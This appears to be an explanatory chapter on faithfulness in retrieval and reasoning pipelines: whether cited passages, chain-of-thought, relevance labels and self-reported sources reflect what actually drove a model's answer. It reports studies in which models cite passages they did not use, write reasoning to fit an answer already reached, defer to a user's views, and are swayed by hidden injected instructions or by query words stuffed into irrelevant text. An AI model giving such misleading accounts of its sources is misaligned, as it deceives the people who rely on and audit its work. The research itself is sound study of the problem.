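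In the death investigation pipeline, the model is unlikely to have memorized a particular case, because the reports are de-identified and restricted. It can still use general assumptions from its training, such as that people who lose their jobs often run short of money. The model could combine that assumption with a sentence about a dismissal to answer yes for financial problems, and the log would show only the sentence.

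One solution is a last stage with no such memory. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 system by Lyu and colleagues that rewrites a question in a formal language or code, which a program then executes. The code fully determines the answer, as it does in the middle step of Pehlke and Jansen's planning tool. Developers can hand a rubric to a program in the same way. It is still uncertain how the model that writes the code arrives at it. The model has the whole question, and nothing in the design stops it from working out the answer first and then writing a program that prints it. A reader would notice a program that only prints "yes", but might not notice one that uses wrong numbers chosen to produce that answer.

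Viteri and colleagues applied the same restriction to reasoning in ordinary language. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write a short piece of reasoning and then answer with the question removed from the prompt. They trained a comparison model the same way but left the question in the prompt. Across five datasets, the restricted model averaged 66.6% accuracy and the comparison model 70.2%. The gap was widest on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (55.5% against 68.7%). The restricted model did slightly better on the science questions of ARC-Challenge.

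They then damaged the reasoning by deleting words, changing characters or cutting off one end. The bottleneck version lost 25.0 percentage points more accuracy than the open one on ARC, and 5.3 points more on grade-school mathematics. On long addition it lost 1.5 points less, but both models were already highly sensitive to damage there because nearly every digit in the working matters.

Viteri and colleagues also considered whether the reasoning might hide the answer in a code. Other models, including the small and old GPT-2, became better at predicting the answers from the same text as training went on. This is good evidence against an elaborate code, but much weaker evidence that the reasoning doesn't simply state the answer, since GPT-2 could copy it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) hypothesizes that models reading a finished chain mostly follow the answer it states and rely less on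 the steps before it. Viteri and colleagues claim only that the reasoning is enough to produce the answer. They accept that the model could have computed the answer while reading the question and written the reasoning to fit.

### Subquestions in separate contexts

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) note in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* that Lyu and colleagues did not explicitly measure faithfulness. Radhakrishnan's group measured it for a pipeline that limits what the middle stages can see but not what the last stage can see.

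In factored decomposition, the model first splits a question into subquestions. For "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?" it asks when each band formed. The model answers each subquestion in a fresh call whose prompt leaves out the original question. It can then use those answers to revise the remaining subquestions, and it repeats this process until it has enough information. The last call receives the original question, the answer options and all the subquestions with their answers.

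The last stage thus computes Y = f(X, M), and it can still produce Y from X without using M. The restriction applies to how M is produced. A misleading hint in the original question can reach a subanswer only if the subquestion's wording conveys it.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared this with ordinary chain-of-thought and with chain-of-thought decomposition, an intermediate method in which the model writes the same kind of subquestions and answers in a single call. They tested one Anthropic model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, on 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests.

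The truncation test cut the reasoning off after each step and checked whether the model already gave its eventual answer. The sensitivity score is higher when the model needs more of the reasoning to reach that answer. In the corruption test, the model inserted a mistake into one step and regenerated the steps after it, and this altered reasoning replaced the original. The biased-context tests left the reasoning alone and added a hint to the prompt. In one, the user suggested a wrong answer, and in the other, every worked example had "A" as its correct option.

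| | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to truncation | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by corruption | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change, wrong answer suggested (points) | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Accuracy change, examples always "A" (points) | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

Factored decomposition did best on every test of faithfulness, but it was 4.2 points less accurate than chain-of-thought, though still 2.1 points more accurate than worked examples without reasoning. Some of the loss came from subquestions that made no sense without the original question. In other cases the subanswers supported more than one option, and the log did not record why the model chose the one it did.

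The test results for the intermediate method are mixed. Its answers changed in response to corruption three times as often as chain-of-thought's, but they followed the user's suggestion more often. The always-"A" test showed little difference between the methods, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues attributed the 2.1-point gain to noise.

The corruption figure is also consistent with frequent bypass. The team estimates that more than two-thirds of the corrupted samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer. Only 33.6% of answers changed under factored decomposition, so the model kept its answer in at least about half of the cases where the reasoning no longer supported it.

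A smaller effect from a hint need not mean more faithful reasoning, as a further experiment shows. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had users introduce themselves with a political, philosophical or professional opinion and then ask a related question. With factored decomposition, 14.7% of the answers went against the user's view, compared with 4.7% for chain-of-thought. But the model often discussed the user's views in its reasoning, so their influence was not hidden. The team thinks factored decomposition followed those views less often because its subquestions did not pass on the relevant details, and does not count the result as clear evidence of greater faithfulness.

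## Whether the answer came from the retrieved passages

Parametric memory is a bigger concern for questions about public facts than for questions about a private file. Suppose the housing office also wants to know how many weeks' notice the law requires. The retriever finds a government page that gives the figure as four, and the last stage answers "four weeks" and cites the page. A model trained on much of the web might have given the same answer without the page.

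A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, using the prompt and the weights learned in training to compute a probability for every possible token. A passage in the prompt raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others, but an answer that was common in the training text can be so probable without the passage that it remains the most probable with it. When the passage and the training text support the same answer, as with the four weeks, the log looks the same whichever one produced it. To distinguish between them, researchers delete passages or change their content.

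### Deleting passages

The simplest deletion test is *leave-one-out*. The tester removes one passage, s, from the retrieved passages C and measures how much less likely the original response R to question Q becomes:

leave-one-out score of s = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without s, Q)

A score near zero means that the response was about as likely without the passage.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, used the same idea to score a *rationale*, a snippet offered as the reason for a classification. Let m(x) be the probability that the model assigns to its chosen answer when it reads the full text x, and let r be the rationale:

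comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good rationale has a high comprehensiveness score, because removing it greatly lowers the model's confidence in its answer, and a low sufficiency score, because the model is nearly as confident with the rationale alone as with the full text.

Suppose the decision stage gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 on the tenant's first file. Deleting the letter but keeping the clerk's status line lowers the probability to 0.93, and keeping only the letter lowers it to 0.90. The letter's sufficiency score is 0.05, which is good because it means the letter alone was enough for the answer. Its comprehensiveness score is only 0.02, because the model could reach the same answer without the letter.

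*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, a 2020 paper, found that text people marked as evidence did not reliably score well on either measure, and that its scores varied greatly from model to model.

Leave-one-out is slow because it needs a run for every passage or sentence. Because it removes only one at a time, it also misses facts that are repeated elsewhere in the text. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scales better. It deletes random subsets of sentences, records the probability of the original response each time, and fits a linear formula that predicts this probability from which sentences were present. A penalty pushes most of the formula's weights to zero, and each sentence's weight is its score. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Because some runs delete both copies of a repeated fact, the formula can give weight to each.

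ContextCite is designed to find the sources that caused a model to make a statement (*contributive* sources), which can differ from the sources that support the statement (*corroborative* sources). If a model misreads a sentence, for example, that sentence causes the claim but does not support it. Malicious instructions in the supplied text can also cause a statement without supporting it. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid such instructions there, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

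Deleting the passages can show that the model was able to answer from memory, but not that it did so. If the answer "four weeks" stays likely after every passage is removed, the model may still have taken it from the government page when that page was in the prompt.

### Changing what the passages say

A substitution test sets the passage against the memory. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917 and replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". Asked whom the US fought in World War I, the model still answered "Germany". They summarized such results with a memorization ratio:

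memorization ratio = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer, and pₛ is the share on which it gives the substitute. If a model gives the original answer to 20 questions out of 100, the substitute to 50 and something else to 30, the ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or about 0.29. The ratio excludes the other 30 answers.

Longpre and colleagues tested only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. A model trained on general search questions went back to the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on news questions up to 75%. This rate rose with model size across models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

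A later paper, *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), points out that the ratio can be low because the model never knew the original answer, so nothing competed with the passage. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found ratios below 3.6% on one set of questions and below 8.5% on another for a model trained with several passages at once. Reliance on memory grew as the retrieved passages became less likely to contain the answer. How much a model relies on its passages therefore depends partly on how reliable they were during training.

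Researchers still use these altered passages, as in *Accept or Repair* (2026), which tests a method for making models follow the supplied text. Other studies measure the conflict between memory and passage with probabilities instead of whole answers. *Search From the Start* (2026) gives a model a passage that wrongly puts Einstein's birth in 1889 and computes log P(1879) − log P(1889), which is positive when the model gives the remembered year a higher probability. Without passages, a model trained to search from the start did worse than a comparison model, but with them it was better at giving the answer they supported.

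### How often answers come from memory

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) report the fullest measurement for answers with citations. They had each model answer 800 factual questions from five retrieved passages and cite the passages it used. A program then looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. It replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from memory if the model repeated the original number, and from the passages if it gave the false one.

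When asked who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, Qwen2.5-7B dated the film to 1977 and cited three passages, although the edited passages gave the year as 1952. On another question, it followed the edit and gave 1967 as the year Apple released the first iPhone, which is wrong but faithful to the passage.

The models were five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and one version of Meta's Llama. The number before "B" is the parameter count in billions.

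| Model | Claims with a clear result | From memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of their memory claims, about as often as to claims from the passages. The presence of a citation therefore tells a reader almost nothing about where the claim came from. (The planting test, which adds a statement to an unrelated passage to see whether the model cites it, examines the choice of citation more directly.)

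Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often, but the evidence comes mainly from the smallest and largest models, since the error margins for the 3B, 7B and 14B models overlap. Model family mattered at least as much as size. Llama answered from memory at nearly twice the rate of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

The rate also depended heavily on how far the program moved a date:

| Distance from the true year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
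|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model is right to reject a date that moves a film back by 150 years, so the larger edits partly measure how implausible the false date was. Abbas and colleagues accept this and regard the smallest edits as the closest to a pure test of where a claim came from. The share of Qwen2.5-7B's claims that came from memory also depended on the prompt, rising from 5.4% with no worked examples to 12.6% with four. Going from one retrieved passage to ten made no clear difference.

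The first version of the experiment overstated how often models answered from memory, because the program edited the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029 in its text, and a model that took 2016 from the title was counted as answering from memory. The team found the error when human annotators disagreed with 18 of 97 automatic labels, 15 of them for this reason. Editing the titles as well, and dropping cases where the question itself gave the true value, lowered the measured rate of answering from memory from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

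The largest Qwen model (14B) often flagged the edits. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the false year, 2029, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. In about a quarter of its cases (140), it reported the false value, gave the true one and disputed the source. The 7B model did this once. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages because they assert the passages' value. Excluding them would raise the 14B model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Neither figure is clearly right, since these answers draw on both values and identify which one is in the source.

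The rates cover only claims with a number that the program could swap. About 70% of the answers to these factual questions contained one, but only 16.5% of answers in a set of longer explanations did. In 19% to 24% of the tested cases, the answer contained neither the true value nor the false one, and the team discarded those cases. The team tested no model above 14 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the rate keeps rising with size. The substitution requires only a second answer, so anyone could run it on a commercial model.

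### Detecting memory without an edit

A developer would prefer to spot memory claims without rewriting the passages for each one. Abbas and colleagues tested ten methods, using their substitution results as the answer key. They scored each method by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen memory claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen passage claim. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

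| What the method measures | Lowest to highest of six models | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Whether any passage supports the claim | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Largest drop in likelihood when one passage is deleted | 0.54 to 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Likelihood of the sentence with and without the passages | 0.60 to 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Uncertainty at the disputed token with and without the passages | 0.70 to 0.88 | 0.79 |

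The first row is an *entailment checker*, a model that judges whether one text follows from another, which developers commonly use to verify citations. Three other checkers did no better. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalization, arguing that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written. This is a good reason for support checks to fail in ordinary use, because even a perfect checker will pass a claim when the model's memory and the passage agree.

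That explanation fits the scores in the table poorly, because the edit had removed the remembered value from every passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 passages cited for memory claims contained the value claimed. A competent checker should have caught the mismatch, but the checker's average support score was higher for memory claims (0.329) than for passage claims (0.214). These checkers were evidently bad at detecting wrong dates, and testing whether a passage supports a claim cannot establish where the claim came from anyway.

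Leave-one-out did only a little better, and ContextCite scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B. Deleting a passage removes support for the true date and every rival date at once, without forcing the model to choose between them. If another passage repeats the date or the model remembers it, the answer's likelihood hardly changes, regardless of where the answer came from.

The best methods compared the model's probabilities with and without the passages, only at the token that carried the disputed value. If the model assigns high probability to "1977" with no passages in the prompt, the passages can raise it only a little, and the claim that the answer came from them is suspect. Averaging over the whole sentence weakens this signal, because perhaps one token in a dozen carries the date.

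But a model that can recall a date may still have taken it from the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without passages for 220 claims. After the edit, it kept the remembered value for 29 of them and followed the passages for the other 191. Among claims that the model already knew, the AUROC fell to 0.651. The method is not yet usable as an alarm, because at best 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory.

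It is also unclear what the answer key records. In the unedited prompt, the passage and the model's memory both pointed to 1977, and either may have been enough, just as either the letter or the status line was enough in the tenant's file. The substitution test shows which source the model follows when the two conflict. The original answer may have no single source, because the two agreed.

### Facts that changed after training

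*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) uses 225 facts that really changed instead of invented conflicts. The facts include a footballer's club, a company's chief executive and a warning on a drug label. Each changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff that the tested models' developers had reported. Every fact has an outdated value, which a model could have learned in training, and a current one, which it should find by searching.

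The first test used GPT-5.6 Luna, a small commercial model from OpenAI, with its own web search. In one case the prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Enrique Lores had replaced him on 1 March, but Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered that Chriss was CEO, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site.

To compare models fairly, the team then gave Luna and six set-ups of open-weight models the same ten search results for each fact. Each result had a title, an address and a short *snippet* of text, and one of them always led to a page with the current value. The models could open pages, but the share of cases in which they opened none ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for Qwen3-8B. With its own search, Luna opened none in 53.6% of cases.

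| | No page opened | Page opened but not cited | Opened page cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated answers | 6.4% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Citations that contradict the answer | 6.4% | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Walters and colleagues call the citations in the second row unfaithful, but their test was whether the cited page contradicts the answer. Outdated answers and contradicting citations tend to occur together. When a model answered an open question and cited a source, the source contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 cases where the answer was outdated and in 6 of 694 where it was current.

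The table does not prove that reading a page prevents errors, since weaker models may both read less and err more. A further experiment is better evidence. For 50 athletes who had changed clubs, the team asked three models whether a claim naming the old club was accurate, and varied what the model had to go on. These are the shares of replies that wrongly accepted the claim:

| | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-8B |
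|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 25/50 | 5/30 | 1/50 |
| Search results to browse | 14/50 | 11/47 | 16/49 |
| Athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0/50 | 1/50 | 8/49 |

Putting the page in the prompt removed nearly all the errors for two models and half for the third. Gemma had not opened a page in any of its 14 failures with search results.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, however. Qwen3-8B accepted the old club more often with search results than without any evidence. Caution may explain some of that difference, since the models could answer that they were unable to verify a claim. But the search results may also have caused the error, because a snippet gave the old club for 70% of the sports facts. An outdated answer may therefore have come from an outdated snippet. The team did not run a substitution test on the snippets, which would be needed to tell whether such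 an answer came from the snippet or from memory.

The remaining puzzle is why a model sometimes keeps the old answer with the right page in front of it. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and a technique called the *logit lens* converts the state after each layer into scores for the next token, as if that layer were the last. Walters and colleagues gave three models a fact sheet that stated a player's old club and asked for the current one, both with and without the player's current Wikipedia page. They then measured how far the page moved each club's score in the upper third of the layers:

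Δnew = score of new club with the page − score of new club without it

Δold = score of old club with the page − score of old club without it

When Gemma gave the new club, Δnew averaged 19.03 and Δold −21.19. When it failed and kept the old one, the averages were 5.67 and −0.48, so the page still pushed the new club up but hardly pushed the old one down. In Qwen3-8B's failures, the new club ranked above the old one early in the upper layers, then lost its lead in the last few.

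In these failures, the page had a real effect even though the answer did not change. The evidence is limited because Gemma failed only nine times and the team did not alter the internal states to see whether the answer would change too. The fact sheet also put the old club in the prompt, so the page conflicted with other text as well as with the model's memory.

### Ordinary retrieved text

Most substitution tests use short, clear passages that directly contradict the model, but search engines seldom return passages like these. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) collected passages, mostly through web searches, about 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites. Half of the automatically retrieved passages took no clear position or did not contain enough information to judge the claim.

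Hagström and colleagues counted a conflict whenever Llama 3.1 8B's verdict without evidence disagreed with the passage. This happened for 58% of the real passages that supported a claim, compared with 97% of supporting passages in one artificial dataset and 71% of refuting passages in another. They conclude that conflicts are rare in retrieved text, but their figures support only the weaker claim that conflicts are less common there than in artificial datasets. Even that comparison is partly mismatched, because the 71% figure is for refuting passages rather than supporting ones.

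They also proposed a score for how far a passage moves a model. It starts from the probability P of each possible verdict (true, false or none), with and without the passage, and divides the change by the largest change that was possible:

rise: (P with − P without) / (1 − P without)

fall: (P with − P without) / P without

The score is the average, over the three verdicts, of the change in probability as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. The sign is reversed for verdicts that the passage should make less likely. Suppose a passage refutes a claim, and adding it raises the probability of "false" from 0.40 to 0.70 and lowers "true" from 0.50 to 0.25 and "none" from 0.10 to 0.05. Each change is half of what was possible, so the score is 0.5. A negative score means that the probabilities moved, on average, in the opposite direction from the one the passage supports.

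On the artificial datasets, the models followed supporting passages strongly and often moved away from refuting ones. With real passages, they rarely moved away from refuting ones, but supporting passages also influenced them less. No single feature of a passage, such as its length or its similarity to the claim, predicted the score well. The experiments used two fairly small models, so the pattern may differ in current models.

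*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025), a keynote at the information retrieval conference ECIR, reports a finding from the same research group that passages changed models' answers more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change often, where retrieval is most useful. The dates in Abbas and colleagues' experiment were mostly fixed facts about the past, so their rates may understate how much models rely on memory for facts that change.

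Augenstein also reports that larger models are better on average at using supplied text, whereas the larger Qwen models relied more on memory. Both can be true if a larger model is better at extracting information from a passage and has also memorized more facts that compete with it.

### Asking the model which source it used

A simpler approach is to ask the model. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters a one-sentence document and a factual question, then asked whether the answer had come from the document ("context") or the model's own knowledge. They studied what determines the reply to this second question. When the document stated that the capital of France is Tokyo, the models answered "Tokyo" and reported context. When the document was about snow on the hills, they answered "Paris" and reported knowledge.

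The team tested whether the models report on an answer's source by looking at the document again and checking whether it matches the answer. Models store internal states for text they have already processed in a *key-value cache*, which they use when writing more. After the models had answered, the team removed the document's part of this cache or replaced it with that of another document. None of the reports changed, even though the models could quote the replacement document when asked.

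They then took two runs with the same question and the same answer, "Paris", but different documents, and copied the stored states for the question and answer from one run into the other. On all four models, every report switched to match the run the states came from. The report therefore depends on something left over from producing the answer. In two of the models, they found that shifting these states along one direction could reverse nearly every report. Making the same shift while the model was still answering often switched the answer itself between "Tokyo" and "Paris".

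This means that a model's report about its source need not be a guess made from the finished text, but the report may still be inaccurate. A model that reads "The capital of France is Paris" names the context as its source, although it already knew the answer and may not have needed the document. The stored trace might record only that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it. Afendulev and colleagues leave this open. They also kept only runs in which the report matched what they expected, so an error rate cannot be calculated from their results.

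How a developer asks also matters. In these experiments, the model that answered the question was still using its own stored states when it was asked about the answer. A separate explanation stage does not have those states if it receives only the finished answer or runs on a different model.

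## What a relevance label says about the decision

In the tenant's file, the relevance stage marked the letter of 3 April "relevant" and the phone note "not relevant", and only the letter went on to the last stage. A label used this way is a *gate*, because text marked "not relevant" never reaches the decision. Other pipelines only *record* the label. The last stage receives every passage, and the label appears beside the passage in the prompt or only in the log.

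| | "Relevant" | "Not relevant" |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | The last stage received the passage and may have used it | The last stage did not receive the passage |
| Recorded in the prompt | The last stage received the passage and the label, and may have ignored either | The same, so the passage may still have decided the answer |
| Recorded only in the log | The label had no effect | The label had no effect |

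A gate, such as the relevance check in the death investigation pipeline, therefore explains an omission much better than it explains a decision.

Neither kind of label shows why the model chose it. A model would write "Letter: relevant" whether it had recognized a notice to leave or merely matched the word "notice" in the question.

### A gate with three settings

*Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Corrective RAG, a pipeline that uses labels to choose where its source text comes from. A small fine-tuned model scores each retrieved document against the question. If at least one document scores above an upper threshold, the label is "Correct", and the pipeline keeps the most relevant parts of the documents. If every document scores below a lower threshold, the label is "Incorrect", and the pipeline discards them all and searches the web. In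 all other cases the label is "Ambiguous", and the pipeline combines both sources.

Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, rebuilt the system with a different answering model and tested it on 1,385 questions about little-known subjects. Accuracy was 78.1% when the label was "Correct", 19.3% when it was "Ambiguous" and 36.1% when it was "Incorrect". Yalavarthi compares the 78.1% with an ordinary retrieval pipeline's 51.4%, but the 51.4% covers all the questions, including those with poor documents. On all the questions, the pipeline with labels scored 54.4%, a gain of only 3 points.

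A gate may explain little about the decision. The pipeline discarded every document for 36.1% of the questions, but the model still answered 73% of the country questions in that group correctly from parametric memory. On a set of science questions, the label was "Ambiguous" 88.3% of the time, and accuracy was almost the same with the labels (85.2%) as without them (84.8%).

### Asking a model to mark the relevant text

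A labeling model can give a reason for its label by marking the text that makes a document relevant. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) tested how well models do this, using the INEX 2009 and 2010 collections from a contest for search systems. Human assessors had read Wikipedia articles for 120 queries and highlighted all the relevant text and nothing else. They found 4,858 relevant articles for the 2009 queries and 5,471 for the 2010 ones, and about two-thirds of these articles contained a single highlighted passage.

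Saha and colleagues gave the model two tasks in separate prompts. In the first, the model received a query, a description of what the searcher wanted and an article, and had to judge whether the article was relevant. In the second, it also received six worked examples and had to copy out the relevant text, which a program then compared with the human highlighting.

On the first task, the models differed mainly in strictness. These are the shares of 2009 articles they labeled correctly, with the non-relevant articles grouped by how highly the contest's search systems had ranked them:

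| Model | Relevant articles | Non-relevant, ranks 1–100 | Non-relevant, ranks 700–800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.4% | 30.1% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61.0% | 77.6% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.8% | 80.6% | 89.7% |

Llama's 90.4% is less impressive than it looks, because it also called about 70% of the highly ranked non-relevant articles relevant.

For the second task, precision is the share of the copied text that people had highlighted, and recall is the share of the highlighted text that the model copied. Both varied with the worked examples:

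| Model | Precision, 2009 | Recall, 2009 | Precision, 2010 | Recall, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51–56% | 61–71% | 46–52% | 60–70% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58–62% | 67–81% | 53–61% | 70–84% |

Roughly 40% of the text that GPT-4.1-mini selected as relevant in a 2009 article was therefore text that people had not selected. The recall figures overstate how well the models did, since a model that copies the whole article scores 100%. Llama copied more than half of the article in 80.7% of the 2009 cases when given the examples that produced its best recall.

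Precision was lowest when a short relevant passage stood in a long article. It was also lower when the relevant passages were scattered. On 2009 articles, GPT-4.1-mini's precision was 61.6% with one relevant passage and 49.5% with several. Better examples raised precision on some of the hardest cases, where Llama and GPT-4.1-mini had never exceeded 20%. On the 2009 cases of this kind, GPT-4o-mini averaged 25.2% with the best of the original examples and 34.2% with examples in which only a small part of each article was relevant.

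All these figures measure agreement with people, not what caused the labels. Copying out the passages cannot have caused the labels, because the model did that in a separate call. The results suggest that the passages and labels often conflicted. GPT-4.1-mini labeled about 1,900 of the relevant 2009 articles non-relevant, but when the other prompt asked for the relevant text, it replied that there was none for at most 340 of them, so it must have copied out supposedly relevant text from more than 1,500 articles that it had labeled non-relevant. Saha and colleagues could have tested whether a passage influenced a label by deleting the passage from the article and asking for the label again.

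Human reference labels have gaps too. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) examined a common benchmark assumption that retrieved documents lack the answer if none of them is labeled relevant. According to a model that read the documents, 28% of such sets contained the answer with the weakest search method, and 72% did with the strongest. A small model answered 62% to 67% of the questions correctly from these sets, but only 1% when it had no documents and could decline to answer. One document labeled negative contained, word for word, the same passage about glucose meters as the document labeled relevant. Scoring a relevance stage against such labels would penalize it for passing on text that contained the answer.

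### What moves a label

In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) tested the labeling stage by changing the passages it received. They took passages that both a model and human judges had rated 0 on a relevance scale from 0 to 3, and inserted the words of the query at random places. Many of the labels rose, in GPT-4's case mostly to 1. The researchers also inserted the query into 100 words of random nonsense. When the prompt asked for a number without an explanation, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these passages "perfectly relevant".

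GPT-4o mostly did not label the nonsense passages relevant, and all the models date from 2023 or 2024, so the rates are probably out of date. The experiment still shows that a label can depend on matching words when the passage has nothing to do with the question. This is consistent with the errors on real passages, where GPT-4, given the same prompt, was right for 92% of its "non-relevant" labels and 56% of its "relevant" labels.

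Saha and colleagues report a contrary finding. Among highly ranked non-relevant articles, Llama's relevance score correlated only weakly (0.26 and 0.28 in the two collections) with a standard measure of word overlap with the query. This is weaker evidence than the insertions because the articles had all ranked in the top 100 for their query. Most of them probably shared many words with it, and such limited variation in overlap would weaken the correlation.

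To find which words drove the labels in Corrective RAG, Yalavarthi used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each token raised or lowered a model's score. For a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, "Henry" raised the score of Feilden's Wikipedia article by 0.150 and lowered that of a text on mitochondria by 0.280. A correct document about who directed *Titanic* scored low, and part of the film's name lowered its score. Yalavarthi concludes that the labeling model mostly matches names instead of judging meaning. The analysis covers only nine cases, but the conclusion would explain why the labels were so uninformative on science questions, which rarely name anyone.

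The label also depends on which model assigns it. Ingram, Banerjee and Fox (2025), in *When LLMs Disagree*, gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B the same prompt and about 46,700 research abstracts, and asked whether each contributed to a United Nations development goal. The two models agreed on 83.6% of the labels, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.467 because both labeled most abstracts relevant. Their disagreements followed a pattern. Among the disputed poverty abstracts, Llama tended to accept those about health care and insurance, and Qwen those about inequality and tax. When the team ranked the disputed energy abstracts by similarity to an average one, Llama had accepted 19 of the top 20 and Qwen had accepted one. The output of either pipeline would not show which abstracts the other model would have accepted.

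A change in the prompt's tone can shift a label. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, kept the scoring instructions identical and varied only the wording around them, from rude to deferential. Seven of the eight models showed small or irregular changes. DeepSeek V4 Flash became stricter at both extremes, which raised its agreement with the human judges from a kappa of 0.430 to about 0.48. Zhang and Li think the tone changed how severely the model scored rather than how well it could tell good passages from bad ones. The models' rankings of passages changed much less than their scores. A gate depends on the scores, however, so a passage just above the threshold drops out when the model becomes slightly stricter.

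*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found no consistent improvement in relevance labels across successive model versions. With one prompt, Gemini Flash matched human labels most often in version 3.6 (48.3%) and less often in 3.7 and 3.8. Mackenzie (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found that models often overrate passages and do so with high confidence, so a confidence score beside the label would not reliably reveal these mistakes.

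### Relevance scores and correct answers

If relevance labels identified the text that mattered, they should help to predict which answers are right. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Atomic Information Flow*, tested this. GPT-4.1 answered questions from a set of passages. A smaller model then split the passages into single facts, scored each fact's relevance to the question from 1 to 5, and matched the facts in the answer to those in the passages. This gave a measure of how well grounded the answer was:

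groundedness at K = answer facts that match a passage fact scored K or higher / all answer facts

Groundedness at K = 0, where every passage fact counts, was the best predictor of a correct answer on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The prediction weakened as K rose, although the team had expected the relevance scores to improve it.

The model assigned the scores after GPT-4.1 had answered, so they cannot have influenced the answers. One possible reason for the result is that a necessary fact can look irrelevant on its own. To find out where a film's director was born, for example, a model needs the fact that names the director, even though that fact has nothing to do with birthplaces. The scores were also erratic. For a question about which American country singer with a career of almost 60 years made a certain album, the fact that a British broadcaster's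 career had lasted almost 60 years scored 1, while the same fact about a medieval Irish judge scored 2. This test is reported only for MuSiQue.

### Flipping a label

The direct way to test a relevance label is to reverse it and see whether the decision changes. Published experiments that reverse one label at a time are hard to find, but two similar studies changed many labels at once.

Gao and colleagues had a small model, Gemma 3 4B, choose which passages to keep, and removed the rest before GPT-4.1 answered. On HotpotQA, another set of questions that combine facts, accuracy was 91.6% with every passage and 54.7% with Gemma's selection. Training Gemma on which passages had contributed to earlier answers raised accuracy to 82.7%. Gemma's initial selection turned at least 36.9% of the answers from right to wrong, so its labels mattered as a group, but the figures don't show which label mattered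 in a given case.

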